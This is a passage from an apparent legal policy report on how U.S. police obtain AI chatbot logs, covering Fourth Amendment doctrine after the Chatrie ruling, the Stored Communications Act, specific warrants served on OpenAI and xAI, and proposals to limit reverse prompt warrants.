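One method would be to ask participants some weeks beforehand to list private facts about their concern, and then check which ones they mentioned. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) used a language model for a similar task, checking whether an AI agent's messages contained sensitive items that participants had listed. The model's judgments agreed closely with a human coder's on 180 items, but it sometimes made mistakes, such as treating an ordinary discussion of a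 budget as a disclosure of financial difficulties. People who do not know which notice each participant saw should therefore check a sample of the results.

Asking participants what they believed about access would also be important, but their memory of the notice would be an unreliable way to group them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 29.5% of the control group remembered an AI label they had not been shown. The main analysis should therefore compare people by the notice they were assigned. A change in belief would also not be enough to show that people behaved differently. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a banner above an eight-turn chat changed what people thought of a flattering assistant but did not reduce the assistant's influence on them.

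The experiment would have to be large. If 50% of the control group mentioned a particular private fact and the government notice reduced this to 45%, the researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group, or nearly 4,700 across all three, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to count anyone who closed the chat on seeing the notice, since those people may be the most frightened.

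Volunteers who know that researchers will read their chats may hold back regardless of what the notice says, which would make the notice's effect look smaller. Storing the conversations would also create a privacy risk. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), which describes a tool for such studies, warns that every message ends up in the researchers' database and with the company that supplies the model. A provider could reduce both problems by running the experiment on its own service, with users' consent, and giving researchers only the counts. Repeating the notice over several weeks would show whether people get used to it.

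The most informative comparison would be between the notice about the government and the notice about the provider's staff. If people disclosed less only when the notice mentioned the government, a credible warrant rule might reassure them. If both notices had the same effect, people would mainly fear that anyone could read their chats, and they would probably benefit more from chats the provider cannot open than from a warrant rule.

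## Whether the Fourth Amendment protects chat logs

Courts have not yet decided whether the Constitution requires the police to get a warrant to obtain chat logs. OpenAI's policy does require one. The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". Judges first ask whether the government carried out a search. If it did, they ask whether the search was reasonable, which usually requires a warrant.

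The argument over chat logs is mainly about whether obtaining them counts as a search. Suppose the police want to read the truck driver's question about multiple sclerosis. If obtaining it from OpenAI is not a search, the Fourth Amendment does not restrict them, and the driver has to rely on statutes and company policy for protection.

The closest precedent is *Chatrie v. United States*, a U.S. Supreme Court decision of 29 June 2026 about location data on Google's servers. The justices drew on nearly sixty years of cases about how much privacy people keep when a company handles their information, but they did not mention AI.

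### From telephone calls to mobile phones

To decide whether the government had conducted a search, courts once looked mainly for a physical intrusion onto someone's property. That changed with *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents recorded a man's calls with a device on the outside of a public phone booth. The agents never entered the booth, but the Supreme Court held that they had conducted a search. Later courts took their test from Justice John Harlan's separate opinion. Under that test, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that a person actually has and that society accepts as reasonable.

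The third-party doctrine limits the *Katz* test. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cheques and deposit slips that investigators obtained from his bank. The Court reasoned that he had voluntarily given the information to the bank, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and had taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the telephone harassment case on which Kerr relies, applied the same reasoning to dialled numbers. The Fourth Amendment therefore protects what a caller says but not the number dialled, although both pass through the phone company.

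Email was harder to classify because the provider stores the words themselves. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the government had made an email provider hand over thousands of a customer's messages without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that this was a search. It compared the provider to a post office or phone company, which carries messages meant for someone else, whereas the bank in *Miller* had received the customer's information for its own use. The court also held that the Stored Communications Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government obtain emails without a warrant.

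*ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) relies on *Warshak* as the main authority for protecting prompts, because a prompt, like an email, is something a user writes and entrusts to a provider. But the decision binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and the Supreme Court has never ruled directly on stored email.

The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone connected to. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. It declined to apply the third-party doctrine because the records revealed far more about a person's life than cheques or dialled numbers do. It also reasoned that Carpenter had not really "shared" the records, because a phone generates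 them automatically and people can hardly take part in modern life without one. The Court described the ruling as narrow and did not decide whether police could obtain less than a week of records without a warrant.

### What the Court decided in *Chatrie*

In May 2019, an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Security footage suggested he had been talking on a mobile phone, but police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which is a reverse warrant for the phones near a given place at a given time.

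Google could comply because of Location History, a feature that more than 500 million people had switched on. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, could place the phone within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. Google first reported 19 anonymous users. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied their movements over two hours, wherever they had gone. The police then chose three for Google to name. One was Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area immediately afterwards.

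Chatrie asked the trial court to exclude the data. The judge found that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. A panel of the appeals court then held that the police had not carried out a search, since Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of his movements to Google. When the full appeals court reheard the case, its judges split seven to seven on that question.

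The Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that police access to Location History was a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, found that everything the Court had relied on in *Carpenter* applied to Location History "as well or better". Cell-tower records had located Carpenter about 101 times a day, within an area of at least an eighth of a square mile. Location History typically recorded a phone's location 720 times a day and was far more precise. Both kinds of record let the police reconstruct past movements they could never have followed at the time.

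The government mainly argued that two hours of data reveal too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that even one trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer can be private. She also rejected the idea that a search begins only when the police have learned a certain amount. The recordings in *Katz* lasted 18 minutes, and an officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house. The two-hour limit also offered little protection, because the police could choose any two hours from a complete record.

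The government then argued that the third-party doctrine applied because Chatrie had switched Location History on, as only about a third of Google's account holders had, whereas Carpenter's phone had produced its records automatically. Kagan answered that Google had repeatedly urged people to turn the feature on and had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google had not told users in the prompt how often it would record their location or that the government might get the data.

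Kagan objected more broadly that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires choosing to use some service. Sending a message through Gmail and adding an appointment to Google Calendar are voluntary, and both put private material on a company's servers. A rule based on each feature's popularity would also be unworkable. The government's lawyer had conceded that the case would be "much closer" if 80% of active account holders used Location History, but nobody could say where the line should fall. Kagan concluded that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

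Kagan also described Location History as "a personal journal" that users consult and can edit. She compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. This comparison strongly supports protecting chat logs. But the Court was deciding a case about location, so a lower court could treat the remark about emails and documents as highly persuasive but not binding.

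### Property and the dissents

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that the police had carried out a search but rejected the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine. He argued that judges have no good way to decide which expectations of privacy are reasonable, and that most Americans do expect privacy in the records their banks, doctors and technology companies hold. He would instead ask whether the police searched a person's "papers" or "effects", and he thought "effects" covered most personal property.

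Chatrie's location data met that test. Google called it "your" information in its agreement, and Chatrie could edit it, export it or delete it from Google's servers. Virginia law also treats computer data as property. Google's right to use the data for some purposes did not change this, because a tenant has Fourth Amendment rights in a home that someone else owns, and a driver who hands the keys to a valet still owns the car.

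Under Gorsuch's approach, protection would depend largely on the provider's terms and on state law. A user who can delete and export chats has some of the rights that Chatrie had. Terms that gave the provider ownership of the conversations would weaken the user's claim. That would be a strange result, because a company could reduce its users' constitutional protection by rewriting a contract that few of them read.

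Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, would have applied *Miller*. In his view, Google was no more a "neutral custodian" than the bank in that case, because it took the location data in return for a service and used the data for its own business, including advertising. Alito also distinguished *Carpenter* because the police had asked for two hours of data rather than a week or more, the search centred on a public place, and people could use their phones without Location History. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined this part of his opinion, adding that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter* but that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements to Google.

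Alito, writing only for himself, also argued that the police had not searched any property Chatrie owned, because Google had sent them a spreadsheet of facts about where he had been, and nobody owns historical facts. This objection would be weaker for a chat log, since the police want the user's own words. Alito warned that the majority's reasoning might eventually extend to Amazon purchases, Venmo payments and Google searches, all of which he thought fell "squarely within the third-party doctrine".

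The Court left open whether the search was reasonable and sent the case back to the appeals court to determine whether the warrant was specific enough, and had enough evidence behind it, at each of the three steps. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps were unlawful. The warrant required officers to "attempt to narrow down the list" but included no criteria for doing so. The officers first asked for the wider data on all 19 users, and reduced the request only because Google insisted.

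Chatrie may gain nothing from the ruling. Courts generally admit evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant later found defective, and the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that this exception will almost certainly apply to him. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that Carpenter lost in the same way after winning in the Supreme Court. The first defendant to establish that chat logs are private could likewise still have the logs admitted as evidence.

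### Applying the tests to a chat log

#### How revealing the record is

The case for protection is strongest here. Location data might show that the driver visited a neurologist, but the chat also reveals the symptoms, the suspected disease and the fact that the employer does not know. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a 2026 conference panel, reports the panellists' argument that chats can reveal even more than the records in *Carpenter*, because they contain people's private thoughts about illness, philosophy and relationships. The police can also search chats as far back as the provider has kept them.

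After *Chatrie*, the amount of information probably doesn't matter, even though a phone records its owner's movements all day and a chat log contains only what the user decides to type, which for some people is only questions about recipes. If obtaining two hours of location data is a search, obtaining a single conversation should be too. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, a client briefing from another law firm, likewise concludes that the nature of the information matters more than how much of it the police request.

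State courts have begun to protect similar records. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court held that people have a privacy interest in their Google search history. It relied on the state constitution and noted that federal courts often reach the opposite result under the third-party doctrine. The court also required particular care with warrants for search histories, because searching is a form of expression. Suarez and Mieczkowski think the point about expression applies more strongly to prompts, in which people often reason at length.

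#### Whether the user has truly shared it

Kagan wrote that Chatrie had not shared his location "in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it". The driver does want OpenAI's system to use the question to produce an answer, so on a literal reading of Kagan's phrase, the driver has shared the question.

But users of Location History also wanted something from Google, which used their data to show them where they had been, update them on their commute and recommend places. The Court accepted that Google also used the records to improve its apps, but still found that users had not truly shared them. It seems to have distinguished between letting a company process information to provide a service and telling the company something for its own benefit. If so, a prompt would be protected, though the Court did not state the distinction in those terms.

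#### How voluntary the sharing is

Chatting with an assistant is more deliberate than leaving a location feature on. The driver typed every word, and nothing suggests OpenAI threatened that the driver's phone would stop working properly if they didn't. Alito and Barrett would probably see this as a clear case of voluntary disclosure.

The panel that Perkins Coie describes argued that AI assistants are becoming "indispensable" in the way that phones are, which is debatable because plenty of people still manage without an assistant. Kagan's reasoning offers a better response, since an email is just as deliberate as a prompt and her opinion treats Gmail as an ordinary phone service whose users keep their privacy.

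Her wording refers to people who use mobile phones, which leaves unclear whether it covers a chat on a laptop. Gorsuch asked, somewhat sarcastically, whether the majority was giving the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial" for anything people share through smartphone apps. It would make little sense to protect the driver's question if typed on a phone but not on a home computer, especially when the same chat appears on both. The comparison to emails and documents also concerns what Google stores, whichever device the user wrote on.

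#### Whether the record is the user's own

Users write their prompts, return to old chats and can delete them, so a chat history resembles the "personal journal" in *Chatrie*. The provider's model writes the replies, but authorship alone did not decide that case. Google had generated the location records, as Kerr stressed, yet the majority emphasised that users consulted and could edit them. A reply also tends to reveal the question, as an answer listing the early signs of multiple sclerosis would reveal most of what the driver asked.

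Other parts of the record resemble different precedents.

| Part of the record | Closest precedent | For protection | Against protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and uploaded files | Emails in *Warshak* | The user wrote or chose them | The user addressed them to the provider's system |
| Replies | Location History in *Chatrie* | The user requested and consults them, and they reveal the prompt | The provider's model wrote them |
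| Saved memories | Location History in *Chatrie* | They describe the user's life, and the user can delete them | The provider creates them to run its service |
| Safety scores | Cell-tower records in *Carpenter* | They can reveal what the chat was about | The provider makes them for its own purposes, and the user never sees them |
| Name and payment details | Bank records in *Miller* | They can identify a pseudonymous user | They are ordinary business records |

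Safety scores are the hardest records to classify as protected or unprotected. Users have no control over them, which counts against protection on both Kerr's view and Gorsuch's. But the Court protected cell-tower records because of what they reveal, even though most phone owners don't know those records exist either.

### Recipient or carrier

A prosecutor could accept that chats are intimate and still argue that the driver told OpenAI about the symptoms. The Fourth Amendment does not protect people whose confidants betray them. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), union leader Jimmy Hoffa had discussed bribing jurors in front of an associate who was reporting to the government. The Supreme Court held that Hoffa had misplaced his trust. It reached the same result in *United States v. White* (1971), where the informant wore a radio transmitter. Alito cited *White* in his *Chatrie* dissent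 as an example of the limits on *Katz*.

On this view, *Warshak* does not help the driver, because an email provider carries a message to someone else, while a chatbot user writes to the company's own system and expects it to understand and respond. That makes the provider the recipient, and the sender of a letter ordinarily loses Fourth Amendment rights in it on delivery.

In his dissent, Alito imagined that Chatrie had hired a travel agency to suggest places to visit and things to do on his road trips, and had let it keep a detailed record of the trips for its own business. Alito argued that under nineteenth-century law, Chatrie could not have objected on Fourth Amendment grounds if a grand jury had demanded that record. An AI assistant does much the same work as the agency, but for many more areas of life.

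The providers' own practices strengthen the argument against protection. Their staff may read chats for safety or to improve the models, and their terms warn users about this. The judges in *Warshak* left open whether an email user would lose protection if the provider announced that it would inspect and monitor messages. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI argued in that suit that the plaintiff had consented to terms stating that it might disclose her prompts to third parties.

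One reply is that Hoffa's associate chose to talk, whereas the police would be forcing OpenAI to hand over the chat. This difference matters morally, but it does not defeat the argument, because the bank in *Miller* was also complying with a legal demand, and a court can usually compel a friend to testify about a conversation.

Another reply is that software is not a confidant. In most cases no human at OpenAI will read the driver's question, and a language model cannot decide to betray anyone. The New York City Bar Association has urged courts to learn enough about how these models work to understand what it means to "disclose" something to one. *Smith* weakens this argument because the Court saw no reason to reach a different result when the phone company replaced its human operators with automatic switches. But *Smith* concerned only the numbers needed to connect a call, and courts have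 not treated the automatic handling of phone calls or emails as a reason to let the police have their content.

The most persuasive reply comes from *Chatrie*. Google was the only recipient of Chatrie's location data and used it in its own business, yet the Court still found a search. The documents and calendars that Kagan mentioned often have no other recipient either. A company can therefore receive information without counting as a confidant who is free to share it with the police.

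A related dispute concerns the Stored Communications Act, whose strictest rules apply to the "contents" of communications. Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two specialists in surveillance law, argue from the statute's history that a prompt qualifies, even though no second person receives it (Stanford CIS, 2026). Their argument is about a statute, so it does not settle the constitutional question, but it weakens the assumption that only messages between people deserve strong protection.

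The terms of service are also a less convincing reason to deny protection than they first appear. According to Woods Rogers' *Your AI Chatbot Just Became a Federal Witness*, the judge in *United States v. Heppner*, a privilege case, relied on Anthropic's privacy policy to find that the defendant could not reasonably expect his chats with Claude to stay private. Saiber's *Federal Court Rules Client's AI-Generated Documents Not Privileged* (2026) responds that many AI privacy policies are structured like those of Gmail, Outlook and Slack, which also allow disclosure to the authorities in some circumstances. If such a clause removed all privacy, *Warshak* would protect very few emails today. OpenAI made a similar comparison in a copyright lawsuit, telling the court that ChatGPT logs deserve the same standard as Gmail messages, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit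 Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports.

The recipient argument remains the government's best chance of avoiding a warrant requirement, because an assistant, unlike a calendar, responds to what people tell it. A court could follow *Hoffa* and *Miller* if it compares the assistant to a human adviser, but would follow *Chatrie* and *Warshak* if it sees the assistant as more like a notebook or an email account. Courts seem more likely to accept the second comparison for ordinary conversations, given how little weight the Supreme Court placed on Google's own use of location data.

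The argument for Fourth Amendment protection may be less convincing when an assistant passes information to other companies. The panel that Perkins Coie describes warned that a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy if a user relies on outside plug-ins or on several AI agents working together, because many businesses could then have access to the data. If the driver asked an assistant to book a neurologist through another company's service, a prosecutor could point to that company as a recipient even if OpenAI was not one. Yet an email can also pass through several companies' systems, so the number of businesses should probably matter less than why each one needs the information.

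### What remains undecided

Police now generally need a warrant to obtain a phone's location records from a technology company, even if the records cover only two hours. *Miller* and *Smith* are still good law, so bank records and dialled numbers remain outside the Fourth Amendment. Just Security notes that the Court has not fully explained why. Card payments can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist as clearly as location records can, and living without a bank account is about as hard as living without a phone.

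Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Just Security calls it "narrow and incremental". Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, thinks it is the most important Fourth Amendment case of the century and dramatically curtails the third-party doctrine. The UNC School of Government is closer to Solove's view, writing that the ruling casts "serious doubt" on the doctrine for digital information. The holding covers only location, which supports the narrow reading, but most of Kagan's reasons would apply equally to other private material on a company's servers.

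In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no federal court decision on whether the Fourth Amendment protects chat histories, and there appears to have been none since. The following month, Richard Kim, a former chief executive charged with defrauding investors, asked a federal judge in Manhattan to block a warrant for his ChatGPT records, arguing that it was too broad and would reveal his communications with his lawyers. The judge told OpenAI not to respond until she had considered the request, according to Lee (2026), in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*. She then refused to block the warrant but left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later, as Suarez and Mieczkowski report. Because the prosecutors already had a warrant, she did not have to decide whether they needed one.

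The same thing is likely to happen in other cases. Providers ask for a warrant before they disclose content, and prosecutors have good reason to get one, because an appeals court could overturn a conviction based on a chat they obtained with only a subpoena. There will probably be no clear ruling until the police obtain a conversation without a warrant and the defendant challenges it. For now, the driver has a strong argument for protection, but no federal court has tested it.

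Even if courts held that the Fourth Amendment fully protects chat logs, the government could still obtain some of them without a warrant. The amendment restricts private companies only when they act for the government, so it would not stop OpenAI from reporting a conversation to the police on its own initiative. The Court also did not decide in *Chatrie* whether agencies may buy personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to demand, a question Solove answers with "Maybe".

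## How police and prosecutors obtain chat logs

The constitutional question remains open, and most of the working rules come from a statute, the Stored Communications Act. Congress passed it in 1986, ten years after the Supreme Court left bank records unprotected in *Miller*. A Senate committee feared that data held by a computer company "may be subject to no constitutional privacy protection", according to the Congressional Research Service, and Congress wanted the Act to fill that gap.

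The Act covers two kinds of provider. An electronic communication service, such as an email company, lets users send or receive messages. A remote computing service, such as a cloud storage company, offers the public computer storage or processing. One company can be both. Section 2702 generally forbids these providers from disclosing the contents of their customers' communications, as Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains. Section 2703 sets out how the government can force disclosure.

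### What a subpoena, a court order and a warrant unlock

Suppose the crash investigators know that the truck driver used ChatGPT, but not what the driver typed. Section 2703 gives them three instruments.

| Instrument | Who approves it | What the police must show | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually no judge | Usually only that the records are relevant to an investigation | Name, address, login times, IP addresses, payment details |
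| Court order under section 2703(d) | A judge | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other non-content records |
| Warrant | A judge | Probable cause | Content, and everything above |

With only a subpoena, the investigators could get the driver's login times. If these showed that the driver had opened ChatGPT two minutes before the crash, the investigators would have evidence of distraction without reading any chats. A court order requires more than a subpoena but less than probable cause, and police used one to obtain Timothy Carpenter's phone location records. A warrant covers only stored chats. To read future chats as the driver typed them, the investigators would need a wiretap order, which is harder to get than a warrant (Pfefferkorn, 2026, *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement*).

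The Act contains exceptions to the warrant rule for content. On some readings, police don't need a warrant if the content is more than 180 days old or the customer has already opened it. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) traces these exceptions to outdated assumptions about technology. The exceptions fit chatbots especially badly because a user sees the assistant's reply at once, so nearly every chat would count as opened. A question the driver asked seven months ago would also be too old for full protection.

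The exceptions matter less in practice than they appear to, because companies have routinely required a warrant before disclosing content since the *Warshak* ruling on stored email. OpenAI's policy does the same. The policy of xAI, which runs the assistant Grok, is vaguer and requires "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

Pell and Salgado would replace the exceptions with a single warrant requirement and let defendants have evidence excluded when the police break certain rules of the Act. The Act currently has no such remedy, so to exclude chats obtained in breach of it, a defendant would have to show that the police also violated the Constitution. A provider that discloses data unlawfully can be sued, but it has a defence if it relied in good faith on a warrant or court order.

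All this takes time, and OpenAI may erase a deleted chat within 30 days. The police can therefore ask a provider, without a judge's approval, to preserve an account's data while they apply for a warrant. OpenAI keeps the data for up to 90 days, and for another 90 on request. If the driver deleted the chat the day after the crash and the police sent a preservation request that week, OpenAI could still have the text almost six months later.

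### Notice, gag orders and emergencies

The police do not have to tell a user about a warrant served on OpenAI for their chats. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to notify users, but a judge can delay that notice with a gag order, for example because a suspect might destroy evidence or flee. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold notice in exceptional cases, such as when someone else may have taken over the account.

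A gag order keeps users from challenging a warrant because they don't know it exists, so only the provider can object before the data leaves its servers. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, asked whether OpenAI would go to court on behalf of these users and whether it had ever tried to get a gag order lifted. Neither answer appears in OpenAI's published reports on government requests.

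The Act permits a provider to disclose data in an emergency without legal process but does not oblige it to. OpenAI requires the officer to describe the danger, explain why there is no time to get a warrant, and say how the data would help prevent the harm. According to its report for the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten such requests and disclosed data in response to one. The report gives no reasons for the other nine. OpenAI may have doubted the emergency or had no data to give.

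### Whether the Act covers AI assistants

These rules protect the driver only if ChatGPT is a covered service and the chat counts as "contents", which the Act defines as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. Congress wrote that definition long before ChatGPT, and it remains unsettled whether the rules apply to chats with it.

Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that courts have in effect already decided that an exchange with a machine can be an electronic communication. For more than 20 years, they have treated the information that passes between a visitor's browser and a website's server as electronic communications, even though no human is on the other end. Courts have disagreed about which parts of these exchanges are content, but they have accepted that search queries and information typed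 into online forms are. A prompt is hard to distinguish from either. Pfefferkorn also considers the assistant's replies content, because they too convey the substance of the exchange.

Salgado and Pell reach the same conclusion from the Act's history. Congress knew in 1986 that people would send data to a computer service to be stored or processed. Users send prompts to an AI company for processing, so the company would also be a remote computing service.

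The federal government seems to agree that the Act applies, at least in one case. In 2025, a Department of Homeland Security agent's affidavit for a warrant to OpenAI cited section 2703's provisions on content. Pfefferkorn reads this as a concession, but admits that the agent may simply have copied the paragraph from a template for email warrants. According to Kyla Lee's *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (2026), OpenAI also cited the Act's disclosure ban when it asked a California court to keep a mass shooter's chats sealed, but the judge refused.

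Lawyers on the panel Perkins Coie describes also thought that many chatbots are probably covered, but they accepted that a court could disagree because the Act's definitions are technical and outdated. In July 2024, a California appeal court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the ban on disclosure because they used their customers' content for their own business. Pell and Salgado (2024) attack the decision in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that trains its models on users' chats. The ruling does not bind federal courts, but a prosecutor could use its reasoning.

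If a court did exclude AI companies, no federal statute of this kind would stop a provider from volunteering chats to the police, and a subpoena might be enough to compel disclosure. The driver would have to rely on the untested Fourth Amendment argument and on OpenAI's own policy. The definitions also shape the government's surveillance powers under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (Pervaiz, 2026).

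### Warrants to OpenAI and xAI

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data came from Maine. Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. They knew the suspect only by a username. An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. In one prompt, the administrator asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*.

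The prompts had nothing to do with the crime, but they could identify the account. In September 2025 the investigators obtained a warrant that described the user by ChatGPT's answers and the user's prompts from about 18 April 2025. It required OpenAI to disclose names, login credentials, session histories, IP addresses and other identifying information for that month. Forbes, which found the case after a court unsealed the records in October, reported that the government also wanted details of the user's other conversations. OpenAI provided a spreadsheet whose contents are not public. The authorities arrested a suspect. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*.

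ChatGPT's replies made this warrant unusually precise. Many people might mention Sherlock Holmes and Q in the same question, but a language model words its answer differently each time. Five pages of the affidavit covered ChatGPT's lengthy replies, so two accounts were very unlikely to match. The government also had ample evidence connecting the person who received those replies to the abuse sites, so Pfefferkorn considers the warrant properly limited.

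The warrant to xAI followed a more traditional investigation. The FBI accuses Simon Tuck of a long harassment campaign against the husband of a woman he knew. Agents searched Tuck's home, seized his devices and interviewed him, and he admitted using AI. They found searches for Grok in his Chromebook's browser history, and in January 2026 the FBI obtained a warrant for his Grok conversations. According to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*, xAI handed over prompts that had generated about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the victim's wife. The FBI also alleges that Tuck used Grok to write a complaint about the man to his employer.

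Here the agents had a named suspect and knew which service he used before they approached the provider. They got a warrant, even though xAI's policy appears to allow disclosure without one. The warrant is still sealed, so it is unclear whether they relied on the Stored Communications Act.

Richard Kim, the former chief executive accused of defrauding investors, could challenge his warrant in advance because he was awaiting trial and already had lawyers. They argued that it covered the wrong dates and would expose their defence strategy, since Kim had used AI tools for "case-related research". The judge gave the government two days to reply, Lee reports. Prosecutors answered that a chatbot is not a lawyer and that nobody can reasonably expect conversations with one to stay confidential, according to Suarez and Mieczkowski. Kim lost, but he had a hearing before OpenAI disclosed anything, which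 a suspect who doesn't yet know about the investigation cannot get.

### Searching the phone instead

Police can often obtain chat logs without going to the provider, because a phone logged in to ChatGPT shows the user's past chats to anyone who unlocks it. The Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014) that officers generally need a warrant to search a mobile phone, even one taken from a person under arrest. They do not need a warrant if the owner agrees to the search.

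Police suspected Ryan Schaefer, a student at Missouri State University, of damaging 17 cars in a campus car park, and he agreed to let them search his phone. They found messages he had sent to ChatGPT shortly after the damage, including "Is there any way they could know it was me". He pleaded guilty and received five years of probation. TechSpot, summarising a review by The Washington Post, quotes Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers as saying that "most people consent. They shouldn't, but they do."

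Price speaks for defence lawyers and gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because people may not feel free to refuse a police officer. The Post's review found chats in only 12 public court cases over two years, though much of the evidence police collect never becomes public.

Consent removes nearly every safeguard described so far. The Stored Communications Act restricts providers, so it does not cover what an officer reads on a suspect's screen. The officer needs no probable cause, OpenAI's lawyers never review the request, and the search may extend to every conversation still in the account. If the truck driver handed over an unlocked phone at the roadside, a ruling that the Constitution protects chat logs would probably make no difference. The sealed chats Christakis proposes would not help much either if the driver could still open them.

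### Reverse prompt warrants

The Maine investigators asked OpenAI to find one person. A provider that can search its users' chats for one prompt can presumably search for others, so investigators might in future use a "reverse prompt warrant" to identify everyone who asked about a certain address or crime. Observers disagree about whether the Maine warrant already was one. The Congressional Research Service and Pfefferkorn treat it as a reverse warrant because it started from a prompt, while Suarez and Mieczkowski call it targeted because the government sought a particular suspect.

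Such a search could resemble the one Google runs when it receives a warrant for a search term. Google's staff write a query and run it against billions of records. The results can include longer searches that contain the same words. Google removes the account names and sends the list to the police, who choose the entries that interest them and then ask for identities, sometimes with a second warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes this procedure and the similar one for locations.

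Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, argues against nearly all such searches. Part of his objection in *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act* (2026) is that the Act probably does not authorise them. Section 2703 was written for requests about a customer's account, but a reverse search begins without a particular customer in mind. Some courts have nevertheless cited that section as authority for geofence warrants.

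Ohm and seven other law professors explain his constitutional objection at greater length in a brief submitted in *Chatrie*, Graham (2026), *Brief of Eight Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*. A warrant normally rests on evidence against the person whose property the police will search. In a reverse search, the police have evidence that a crime occurred, but no reason to suspect any particular person whose records the company searches. The professors compare this to the general warrants of the colonial period, which let British officers search homes at will. They also point out that a match proves very little, since geofence warrants have led police to accuse innocent people who were merely nearby.

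The professors think chatbots would make this worse, because people use them for role play, exaggeration and idle curiosity. A rough calculation supports them. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users asked in a given week how a building might catch fire, a search for that subject would return 800 accounts. Even if one of them belonged to the arsonist, the chance of any given account being the right one would be about 0.1%, and the other 799 users might include novelists, worried tenants and chemistry students. The police would need other facts, such as location, before they had probable cause against anyone.

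Not every court agrees with Ohm, and much depends on when the search takes place. The Fifth Circuit federal appeals court held in *United States v. Smith* (2024) that a geofence warrant was unconstitutional because Google had to search 592 million accounts to answer it, no matter how few it disclosed. The Colorado Supreme Court took the opposite approach in *Seymour*, where police investigating a fatal arson asked who had searched for the address of the house and received five IP addresses. The court gave less weight to the size of Google's database than to the narrowness of the search terms, which greatly reduced the intrusion. In Pennsylvania, the lead opinion in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* went further and found that the average user has no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary internet searches, partly because people can avoid leaving such records by using a library. That reasoning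 is hard to reconcile with *Chatrie*, although that case concerned location data.

The Maine warrant was probably unlawful under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, because OpenAI presumably had to search a vast number of innocent people's chats to find the right one, but under Colorado's reasoning it was about as narrow as a warrant could be. The Colorado view seems more persuasive for a search that can match only one account, since checking a chat for a long, exact passage and finding nothing reveals almost nothing about the person who wrote it. It is much less persuasive for a search by subject, where the company would hand over the private questions of hundreds of people.

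Ohm proposes adding a section to the Act, 2703A, that would ban reverse searches unless Congress specifically allowed them. At first it would allow only geofence warrants, and only for serious crimes, after other methods had failed. A judge would supervise each stage, and the law would cap the number of people police could identify. The ban would seemingly rule out the Maine warrant too, if that counts as a reverse search, which is a real drawback because that case involved child abuse. Congress could reduce this drawback by permitting searches for a passage so distinctive that only one account is likely to match. Utah already restricts both geofence and keyword warrants by statute.

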